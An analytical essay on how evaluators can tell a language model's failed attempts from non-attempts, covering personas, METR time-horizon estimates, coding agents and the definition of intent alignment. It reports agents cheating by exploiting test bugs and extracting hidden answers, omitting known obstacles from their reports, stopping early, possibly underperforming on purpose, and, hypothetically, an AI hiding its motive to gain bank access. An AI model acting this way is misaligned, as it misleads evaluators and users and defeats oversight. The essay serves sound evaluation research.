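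The Assistant axis comes partly from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along it towards the Assistant, they more often completed "My job is to" with a description of work like a therapist's or consultant's. Anthropic suggests that the Assistant inherits traits from such characters. The result fits the persona selection model, but it doesn't show whether the network has aims beyond those of its characters.

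These experiments show that a persona can have a measurable state inside the network and that changing this state changes who the model claims to be. They don't show that the state represents a task. Alex Carter could fix a program or decline to, and we couldn't tell which he was doing from his position on the axis alone. The main directions among personas also accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in internal states during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the responses, which is where one would look for the task.

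### Whose failure counts

A persona identifies who is trying, but it is not an analogue of trying. The seven-year-old persona might answer 54 when asked for the product, or she might say she would rather draw a horse. Both replies are in character, but only the first is an attempt to find the product, so an evaluator can't tell from the persona alone whether a reply is an attempt.

The persona still matters because it can change what an output is aimed at. An evaluator can check for this by extending Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test to the role. If the model is trying to get 7 × 8 right, its answer should stay the same when the child in the prompt is replaced by a mathematics teacher. If it is trying to portray whoever the prompt describes, its answer should change from 54 to 56. If the answer does change, the model gave 54 to portray the child, not because it tried to multiply and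 failed.

Marks and colleagues give a similar account of mistakes in fiction. Suppose a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and intend the character to be wrong, may believe the claim too, or may have another purpose for the number, such as sending readers a coded message. The mistake counts against the author's knowledge of physics only if the author believes the claim. Similarly, a persona's failure counts against the network's ability when the network would have produced the right answer for that persona if it could.

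In the imagined network with Alice and Bob, Bob sincerely tries to recall the 2024 Olympics and can't, so it is false that he would succeed if he tried. But the network can supply the information through Alice. An evaluator who asked only whether Bob was trying would wrongly conclude that the network lacked the information.

A persona's success is easier to interpret than its failure. Milička and colleagues point out that a persona's abilities can't exceed those of the network that simulates it. So if any persona reliably multiplies correctly, and the prompt doesn't supply the answers, the network can multiply. One persona's reliable failure shows much less about what the network can do.

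An evaluator could use this difference to excuse every failure, by supposing that a more able persona has yet to be found. Milička and colleagues come close to accepting this. They describe every test of a model as partly a test of the examiner's skill in finding a suitable persona, and they prefer to say that the personas, rather than the model, lack an ability. To avoid excusing every failure, the evaluator should choose in advance a few personas for whom the right answer would be in character, and count their failed attempts against the network.

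For ordinary questions, the Assistant is a reasonable choice of persona. Zheng and colleagues found no role that worked better than giving the model no role, and Lu and colleagues kept models close to the Assistant without lowering their overall performance. This may not hold for every task. The Assistant often refuses dangerous requests that other characters would fulfil, so evaluators worried about misuse need to test other personas too.

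### Testing personas as an analogue

Personas do well on independence in one respect, because a character can clearly try and fail. An evaluator can also usually tell which character is speaking without knowing the right answer. But to decide whether a wrong answer was part of a portrayal, she has to know it was wrong and ask whether the character would have made that mistake. This is easy to judge when the character is a child who answers 54, but it may not be when the character is a lawyer who misremembers a case.

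The proposal fails on specificity. The Assistant can remain the same character while it multiplies, translates and writes poems in one conversation. Its general aim of being helpful doesn't determine which of these tasks it is trying to do.

It is little better at showing when trying is absent, since almost every response in a chat expresses some persona, including refusals. Even "The working is left to the reader" has an implied author, who was not trying to give the product. One exception comes from earlier work described by Marks and colleagues, in which researchers asked a chat model to repeat a word many times and the output eventually turned into text that resembled its training data. The Assistant persona seems to have been absent from that point on, so the text that followed was probably not its attempt at the request.

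The test of subject requires that whatever tries also has the ability. Personas might seem best suited to pass this test because they supply someone who tries. But the child who tried to multiply 7 by 8 couldn't do it, and the network that could have produced 56 was not the one who tried. An evaluator can avoid this mismatch by making the claim about the network and persona together, for example that a given model can multiply when it answers as the Assistant. Such a claim is useful, but it doesn't cover everything the network can do.

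Whether an observer can detect a persona depends on what they have access to. Whoever wrote the prompt can see any role it assigns. With an open model, researchers can also track the persona during a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the Assistant persona in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or questioned them about their own nature. Unrequested changes of persona should therefore be rare in evaluations that consist of short technical questions.

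## Working agents: cheating, stopping early and what evaluators count

Many evaluations now set tasks that take much longer than a short technical question. An agent may spend hours on a program, reading files, running commands and testing its own code. A single run can include honest work, a search for the answer key and an early stop, yet it gets only one score. Evaluators therefore need a rule for what counts as an attempt before they can publish a result.

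### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has published one of the clearest examples of this problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR runs a model six times on each task, within limits on tokens and time, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length and finds where it crosses 50%.

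A model with a two-hour horizon can consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others, rather than having a 50% chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR makes several decisions about what to count before it fits the curve. It restarts runs when its own infrastructure breaks, adjusts the software around the model to remove spurious failures, and checks whether the model had enough tokens. For most tasks, it estimates the task's length from the times of people who succeeded, so people who gave up don't affect the average. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to change the scores. A cheating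 run normally counts as a failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

That last rule mattered a great deal in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

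METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks, and the uncertainty is large even below that. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the strongest models. When METR discarded Sol's cheating runs, the upper end of the interval was more than five years of full-time work, 160 times the estimate.

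The interval is so wide partly because discarding those runs left no data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce. After METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more.

Without long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on small differences in success rates on shorter ones. Suppose a model solves 95% of one-hour tasks and 85% of four-hour tasks, and the evaluator has no results for anything longer. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of task length would cross 50% at about 29 hours. If the model solved 90% of the four-hour tasks instead, the curve would cross 50% at about 236 hours.

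### What each rule assumes about trying

An evaluator who counts a cheating run as a failure is treating it as an unsuccessful attempt at the task. As with the coding agent that rewrote its tests, this fits trying in the sense of acceptance or reasoning effort, but not directedness. A school might give zero to a pupil who copied her algebra exam as a penalty, but her teacher wouldn't conclude from the zero that she can't do algebra. Counting cheating runs as failures makes more sense as a way to measure how often a user would get honest work from the agent under the same conditions.

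Harding and Sharadin's protocol would probably discard the run, which would imply that it was not an attempt at the task. But discarding such runs brings back the selection problem, because the remaining runs may be on tasks the model found easier to solve honestly.

Counting the run as a success implies that the task was simply to get the scoring program to accept the submission, which Sol tried to do and did. That would be fair if the instructions had asked for nothing more, but the task disallowed some of the strategies METR counts as cheating. Such a success is weak evidence of programming ability, like the output 57 from a model told to repeat that number. It may still be good evidence of cybersecurity skill, which extracting hidden source code can require.

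METR calls these runs "cheating attempts", and in June 2025 it had already described AI systems that "try to 'cheat'". METR can consistently use these descriptions and discard the runs, because an attempt to cheat isn't necessarily an attempt at the assigned task.

The conditional analysis depends on how Sol would have done on these runs if it had followed the rules. The estimate is 11.3 hours if it would have failed every time and over 270 hours if it would have succeeded every time. These are the extremes, apart from sampling error and any cheating that METR didn't detect. Discarding the runs amounts to assuming that Sol would have done about as well on them as its other runs predict.

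METR could not choose between these possibilities from the runs alone. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

A single rule for every run that involves cheating is probably too crude. An agent might work honestly for an hour, fail, and only then look for a hidden answer. That run should count as a failure because it includes a real failed attempt. If the agent looks for the answer first, the run hardly tests its programming. An agent might also discover what the hidden tests check and still write a sound program. A reviewer can often distinguish these cases by reading the log, especially when the order of events is clear.

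In unclear cases, an evaluator could adapt the behavioural test by planting a wrong answer in the hidden source code. If the agent submits that answer, it probably copied it. She could also remove the loophole and run the task again, as Sun and colleagues did when they removed project histories that contained official fixes. METR does something similar when it revises its tasks, and one of its main reasons for changing or removing tasks in January was that they were easy to cheat on.

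METR believes that the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of a task can both affect how often a model cheats. A clearer rule against using hidden files might therefore turn some cheating runs into honest attempts without making the model better at programming.

Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At these rates, the choice of rule would hardly affect Astra's score but could determine most of Gemini's, so it might change how the two rank.

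### Agents that stop early

In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy". For instance, it would return part of a program with a comment that the user should fill in the rest. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and did not intend the behaviour. In January 2024 it released a version meant to leave fewer tasks incomplete.

More recently, an agent stopped early as it approached what it treated as the end of its context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that when the company put the new model into Devin, its coding agent, the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete near that point, even when it had plenty of room. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

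Cognition called this "context anxiety", although its evidence concerned the model's behaviour and not any feeling. Reminders at the beginning of the prompt did not stop the behaviour, so the company added more at the end. It also turned on a million-token context window but let the agent use only 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally.

This is close to a controlled experiment, because the trick changed how much room the model appeared to have without teaching it anything about programming. It suggests that a lack of ability did not cause the shortcuts. But Cognition did not report how many tasks it compared or how many more the agent finished, so the size of the effect is unknown.

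The agent resembles a pupil who misreads the clock and hands in her exam half an hour early. She tried to do the exam, and any mistakes in her finished answers count against her, but her blank pages are little evidence of what she can do. Discarding the agent's whole run would lose useful evidence, so it would be better for an evaluator to correct the misunderstanding and let the agent continue. Checking only that the agent had enough tokens would not detect the problem, since Sonnet 4.5 sometimes stopped with plenty left.

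An agent's version of a long task can also change as it works. Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes to itself that sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. An agent that relied on such a note might do its best at a slightly different task from the one the user assigned. Cognition also found that the agent sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem, which is another reason not to equate total computation with effort on the task.

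Newer models may be less prone to stopping early. In Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research calls Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. This is a customer's endorsement, not a measurement of how often the model finishes its work.

Partial work can also be hard to detect. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". An evaluator who relied on the agent's report might count an unfinished task as a success. Automatic scoring can miss problems too. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work holistically instead of with a scoring program.

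### Refusals and fallback models

An agent may also decline a task, for instance because a cybersecurity exercise looks like a real attack. An evaluator can count the refusal as a failure, discard it, or pass the task to a second model, as Artificial Analysis seems to have done with Claude Fable 5.

Suppose an agent declines 10 of 100 tasks and solves 72 of the other 90. It scores 72% if refusals count as failures and 80% if the evaluator discards them. If a fallback model solves five of the declined tasks, the combined score is 77%. A customer who will use the agent and the fallback together may find 77% the most useful figure. But that figure doesn't measure how the agent would have done on the tasks it declined. If the agent had accepted them all, it could have scored anywhere from 72% to 82%.

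Someone worried about a model being stolen needs to know what the first model can do by itself. For its evaluation of Sol, METR had access to the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. For this purpose, testing a version that refuses less often is more informative than using a fallback model, as long as changing the safeguards didn't also change the model's other abilities.

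### Observation without controls

Watching agents work is a good way to discover behaviour that nobody thought to test for, which is how Cognition found context anxiety. It can also establish that a model has an ability, if the model succeeds repeatedly without help or cheating. Failures are harder to interpret, because the evaluator doesn't see what would have happened if the agent had continued or followed the rules. Models can also underperform on purpose, so an evaluator can't safely infer inability from failure unless she can rule this out.

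Changes in success rates over time are similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that coding agents completed 23% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own in March, and 46% in October. The models may have become more able, but agents may also have stopped early less often, or researchers may have learned which tasks to give them. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could run the March and October agents on the same tasks and compare how their failed runs ended.

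OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. These figures help a manager decide what to delegate, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to ability, because the tasks also differ in how long they take and how easily an agent can tell that it has finished.

METR has since moved towards tasks on which success is harder to define. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered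 none of them useful.

An agent judged by humans has no hidden test suite to extract. But a useless design could be a poor attempt at a useful evaluation or text that merely looks like one. To distinguish these, METR's researchers could ask for evaluations of several abilities and check whether the designs change to suit each one.

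## What ability claims lose if nothing plays the part of trying

Someone scoring a useless evaluation design could drop the word "trying" and record only that the design was useless, without asking whether it was a poor attempt or no attempt at all. She would then lose a word that serves four purposes in claims about what people and models can do: separating "cannot" from "did not", ruling out success by coincidence, excusing failures with an outside cause, and making comparisons fair.

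### The four jobs

Suppose a clinic's chat assistant answers 40 questions about drug doses by advising the patient to ask a pharmacist. If the notion of trying applies to the assistant, these replies leave open whether it could have given the doses. If the notion doesn't apply, we have only a score of zero out of 40, which a model that had never processed a medical text would also get. Researchers who study jailbreaks already rely on this distinction. Harding and Sharadin quote a 2023 study in which Zou and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the harmful request, even if, for example, its instructions for building an explosive were wrong. Zou and colleagues didn't define "attempt", but without some notion of trying, they could not have distinguished a jailbreak that failed from one that worked on an incompetent model.

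Requiring that a model try also stops some successes from counting as evidence of ability. The Tübingen cause-effect pairs are paired measurements, such as altitude and temperature, and the task is to identify which causes the other. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised the collection, so a high score would show little about whether it could work out causes. Mandelkern describes a conflict between two natural thoughts about such cases, that people can do only what is under their control and that doing something shows you can do it. If a novice hits the bullseye by a fluke, the second thought implies that she can hit it and the first implies that she can't. More throws will show whether her success was a fluke, but more questions from the same collection won't show whether GPT-4 can work out causes, because recitation works every time. To rule out recitation,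 we have to ask what the model was doing when it succeeded.

*The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) illustrates the third job with an example borrowed from another philosopher. Someone has tied Ben, an excellent swimmer, to a chair, and he watches a child drown in a lake. We don't conclude that he can't swim. Kittle quotes O'Shaughnessy's view that to try is to do whatever one thinks the action needs, "the rest of the world suitably cooperating". On this view, trying separates what a person contributes to an action from what the world contributes, and the rope belongs to the world's contribution.

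When a coding agent fails because the test server crashed, evaluators need to know what the agent was trying to do before they can tell whether the crash excuses the failure. It does if the agent was halfway through a sound repair, but not if the agent was searching for the answer key, because then it would not have repaired the program anyway.

Kittle also imagines two people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards. Mary can do it only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. They both fail in silence, and Mary wins at a heavy metal concert. A fair comparison would let each choose the music. But if they could choose any conditions, Marty could choose a room with the order of the cards written on the wall. We would disallow the room because someone who reads the order aloud is not trying to memorise it. Harding and Sharadin similarly disallow prompts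 that contain the answer.

### Four substitutes

An evaluator who wants to avoid the notion of trying has several alternatives, each of which does some of the jobs.

| Substitute | Separates "cannot" from "did not" | Rules out coincidence | Excuses outside causes | Makes comparisons fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success under some background conditions | Only if the model succeeds | No | Yes | Partly |
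| Success within many samples | Only if the model succeeds | No | Only brief ones | No |
| Success rate with its test protocol | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Success after brief fine-tuning | Usually | No | No | Partly |

The simplest account, which Harding and Sharadin set out to improve, requires only reliable success under some background conditions. It deals well with Ben, who swims when nobody has tied him up, and it lets Mary and Marty each have their own music. But it also allows the writing on the wall, and it would credit a model with the ability to add for following an instruction to output 57. It also makes it very hard to establish that a model cannot do something, because a hundred failures under one prompt show only that this prompt doesn't work, and there is always another prompt to test.

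Kittle doubts that every activity has normal conditions, so allowing only those conditions may not work in every case. A community may agree on which conditions are normal for walking, but not for memorising a pack of cards. Prompting a language model seems closer to memorising cards in this respect.

Researchers who study reasoning often measure a model's capability by whether it succeeds at least once in many samples. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) define capability by whether a correct answer exists among the responses a model can generate, and estimate it with pass@k, as Yue and colleagues did. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each sample has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 samples, and over a 99.99% chance in 10,000.

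Suppose a user asks for the combination of a stranger's three-digit bicycle lock. The model has no information about it, but a random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. If one correct answer among many samples counts as ability, the model can probably give the combination in 1,000 samples, and with enough samples it can do almost any task that has a short answer.

Sampling gives every possible output some chance, so Kim and colleagues require the chance of success per sample to exceed a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. In practice, they treat a question as beyond a model if all 256 of its samples are wrong, which supports 95% confidence that the chance of success is below about 1.2%. Wang and colleagues used 128 samples, which put their limit at about 2.3%. A model that answers a question correctly once in 60 runs is above one limit and below the other, and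 nothing about the model determines which limit to use. The number of samples can also change how two models rank, so using a threshold in place of trying does little to make comparisons fair.

Counting samples makes sense when someone can easily check each output. A thief standing next to the bicycle can try every combination the model gives him, and an attacker can run a thousand candidate programs to see whether one breaks into a system. Harding and Sharadin similarly allow that a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, may be worrying even if it appears in only one situation. But the thief's success shows what he can get by using the model, not that the model can work out the combination.

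An evaluator could instead report only success rates and how she obtained them, for example that a model solved 62% of 500 problems with one run each, a particular prompt, a limit of 16,000 tokens and no calculator. Her report would be true whatever trying turns out to be. If she wrote some of the problems herself, the model can't have memorised those, and her readers can allow for the missing calculator. They can also compare the result with another model's on the same test, although Mary and Marty take the same test in silence.

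Problems arise when someone uses the score to make a prediction. A company that can provide a calculator and 32,000 tokens needs to know why the model missed 38% of the problems. More tokens will help if the model ran out, and a different instruction may help if it declined to answer. The protocol also needs a rule for refusals and cheating. The choice of such rules moved METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from about 11 hours to over 270. An evaluator who counts every refusal as a failure has implicitly taken a position on non-attempts.

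### Fine-tuning toward the task

Brief fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on the task before testing it, comes closest to replacing trying. Training that rewards correct products should make a model aim at correct products. If it still gets them wrong, the evaluator can treat its errors as failed attempts. Harding and Sharadin point out that the evaluator is then strictly testing a different model, since training changes the weights. But if the training needed very little computation compared with the original training, they accept success as indirect evidence that the earlier model already had the ability. They also suggest measuring how hard the ability is to bring out by how much computation the training needed.

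Training a model on a task doesn't guarantee that it will aim at that task. BERT, for instance, learned its word-overlap shortcut from training on the task itself, so fine-tuning doesn't rule out coincidence.

Reinforcement learning may also have no successes to reinforce. In the version Kim and colleagues describe, a question has no effect on training if all the model's responses to it are wrong. If a model succeeds once in a thousand samples, a set of eight responses, for example, will include a success less than 1% of the time. The evaluator may then have to supply worked solutions, which makes it harder to tell whether she is bringing out an ability or teaching one.

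It can be unclear whether training gave a model a new ability or brought out one it already had. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small mathematics model on its own correct solutions, which added no information from another model, and its accuracy on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. It rose to 74.2% when they instead used solutions from a version of the same model that had gone through reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning had produced good responses that the first model didn't have. But one could also say that these solutions brought out what the first model could already do, since the second version had learned only from whether its answers were right.

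They also limited the teaching by training a model on a stronger model's solutions only to questions the weaker model could already answer occasionally. It became more accurate but didn't solve a wider range of questions. A model that DeepSeek had trained on a reported 800,000 solutions improved in both respects, which they attribute to new knowledge. An evaluator could use the same restriction to bring out an ability with less risk of adding one, but it won't help if the model never succeeds.

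### The model that never tries

Harding and Sharadin raise such a case as a problem for their own account. Suppose post-training worked so well that no prompt, not even a jailbreak, could make a model try to produce hate speech. It seems natural to say that the model can no longer produce it. But the model may still have everything it would need, so "if it tried, it would succeed" may be true. The conditional analysis would then imply that the model can still produce hate speech.

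Lehrer's man with the aversion to red candy is in this position. Roderick Chisholm raised a similar objection in the 1960s. Kittle describes how Chisholm later tried to meet it by adding to the conditional the requirement that nothing already guarantees that the person won't try.

Kittle argues that this is too weak. In his example, Kasumi is deciding whether to go cycling or read a novel. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone her at 1:05 to tell her that she has won a car in a draw she didn't know she had entered. Nobody phones. If she had tried to claim the car at 1:06, she would have got it, and nothing ruled out her trying, but it was not in her power to claim it.

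Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan proposed another condition in 2017. On their account, a person can do something if some action is "practically available" to her and trying that action would bring the thing about. An action is usually available if she could reasonably decide in favour of it, and a man with a severe enough phobia could not. Kittle replies that people can have phobias without knowing it, so a man with a phobia could decide to take the candy and still be unable to try.

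Harding and Sharadin are not sure the conditional is either true or false for a model that never tries, because they mean so little by "trying". If the conditional is true, they can adopt the 2017 condition. For a language model, they measure how available an action is by the total probability of the outputs that would count as doing it. The model in their example gives hate speech almost no probability, so hate speech is hardly available to it, and they can say the model lacks the ability to produce it.

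This is probably the verdict most people want, but it blurs the difference between ability and willingness. Harding and Sharadin said that ordinary post-training leaves a model able to produce hate speech and only makes it try less often. Suppose a model produces hate speech on one request in five before post-training and one in 100,000 afterwards, and its output when it does comply is just as effective as before. On the amended account, the ability is now much less available with that prompt, and a further fall in probability could remove it. A jailbreak may raise the probability again, so the model can keep the ability under other conditions. But an evaluator still needs to decide how low the probability must be under every prompt before the model counts as unable to produce hate speech, rather than as trying less often, much as Kim and colleagues need a threshold for samples.

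The amendment also fits poorly with Harding and Sharadin's view of fine-tuning. If an hour of training restored the hate speech, that would be evidence that the model had the ability all along, but the probability measure implies that it didn't. Both answers are useful, because a customer who can only send prompts won't get any hate speech from the model, while anyone who can change its weights will.

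Kittle objects more generally to conditions of this kind. Philosophers who use trying in the conditional usually treat it as acting under a different description. Asking "Can he try?" is then the same as asking "Can he do it?" If we had a good answer to that question, we would already have an account of ability and would not need the conditional.

This circularity seems less of a problem for language models, because an evaluator can count how often outputs are directed at multiplication without first knowing whether the model can multiply. She would still need the conditional to establish ability, since every product might be wrong even if every output were directed at multiplication.

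### Whether a model has to be an agent

Some philosophers would say that the trying evaluators look for can't exist in a language model. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models are not agents, because an agent has to meet three conditions. It must produce or sustain itself, its norms must come from what it needs to keep going, and it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings.

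A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane, it would break down without nutrients, and it moves itself. ChatGPT depends on people to keep it running, gets its goals from training and prompts, and does nothing until it receives a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that the software that turns a model into a working agent brings it closer to meeting the third condition. Agents that work for hours are presumably closer still, but they don't sustain themselves or depend on success to survive.

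The argument depends on a particular view of the mind. Barandiaran and Almendros admit that if thinking is processing representations, it is difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also conclude that current models are not agents, and they don't require an agent to be alive or conscious. They think some things must be up to an agent, as it is up to a cat whether to scratch the couch but not whether to shed hair, and that what an agent does must also depend on what it has learned and experienced as an individual. They discuss an opposing proposal, by Symons and Abumusab, to study agency as a matter of degree.

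If models are not agents, it may be wrong to say that they have abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "ability" only for agents and says that objects have dispositions, such as a glass's disposition to break. But Kittle points out that we also say a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture. We don't ask whether the atmosphere is trying, because it never refuses or does a different task instead. A language model can do either, so evaluators have to separate those cases from its other outputs, whether or not it is an agent.

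Barandiaran and Almendros's account allows an output to have the structure of an attempt even when nobody was attempting anything. They describe what models do as "purpose-structured", since its form comes from texts that people wrote with purposes. They also use "task" for something that a person can do as an action and a machine can do as an operation.

Harding and Sharadin think a thin notion of trying like this is enough. They expect their account to still hold if models become more like agents, since it began as an account of human ability. The thin notion does seem to be enough for most evaluations, because an evaluator can do the four jobs if something other than success shows what an output was aimed at. It is not enough for a model that never tries, because in that case its proponents doubt that the conditional has a truth value.

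Different claims may also need different analogues of trying. An exam score may require only a count of refusals, while a claim about a long programming job depends on what each run was aimed at. Someone worried about theft of the model needs to know what it does after retraining. Evaluators work this way, but it makes "can" ambiguous. If one company counts refusals as failures and another fine-tunes its model until the refusals stop, they may reach different verdicts about equally able models.

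A defender of any of these positions might add that human trying is no better defined. Kittle recounts how philosophers considered putting "choose", "want", "intend" and "try" into the conditional, and critics produced counterexamples. The philosophers mostly settled on "try" because it assumed least about what action is. These disputes seldom affect whether we think a particular pupil tried to solve an equation, but evaluators of language models often disagree about particular cases too, such as an agent that works honestly for an hour and then copies the answer.

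### Dangerous abilities and aligned AI

The choice matters a great deal when a developer states that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a pathogen. The developer might mean that the model refused every request, that it complied but its instructions would not have worked, or that its instructions were still useless after fine-tuning. Refusals are weak evidence of what would happen if someone stole the weights and trained the model to comply. Failed attempts are much better evidence, especially after fine-tuning, but only if evaluators can tell that they were attempts.

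Harding and Sharadin mention two further difficulties. Testing a model directly for the ability to create new pathogens may be too dangerous, so evaluators often have to infer it from performance on other tasks. A claim about what a model can do is also different from a claim about what its users can do with it. Even if a model can't write malware, inexperienced programmers may be able to write it with the model's help.

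If nothing in a model played the part of trying, a developer could still report what its testers did. It might say that they sent 5,000 prompts, trained a copy of the model for two days on related tasks, and obtained no instructions that experts thought would work. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model cannot give such instructions, but readers could judge which attackers it covers.

An influential definition of AI alignment also relies on the idea of trying. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), he called this property "intent alignment". His stereotypical example of misalignment was an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity, perhaps because it wants a lot of paperclips.

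A claim about ability is about whether the model would succeed if it tried. Christiano's definition of alignment depends on whether the AI is trying, regardless of whether it succeeds. In his example, an AI thinks that its operator likes apples and buys some, but she prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. If nothing could count as trying, this AI would be no different from one that ignored her wishes, since both bought the wrong fruit. Alignment would have to mean doing what the operator wants, so every honest mistake would count against an AI's alignment.

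Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI. He thinks it would be a mistake to infer an AI's motives from its training objective, just as it is wrong to say that people are motivated to have as many descendants as possible because evolution optimised humans for reproduction. He considers "what the operator wants" even harder to define than "trying". He also doubts that calling a system aligned means much if the system is too weak to recognise or communicate with its operator.

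An evaluator could adapt the behavioural test to this definition. Suppose the AI learns that the operator ate all the oranges last week and let the apples rot. If it is trying to do what she wants, it should now buy oranges, whereas an AI that just aims to buy apples will buy apples again. But an AI that is only keeping her happy until she gives it access to her bank account would also switch to oranges. Christiano's definition depends on the AI's motive, which doesn't matter in a multiplication test, and an AI waiting for access to the bank account would have a reason to hide its motive.
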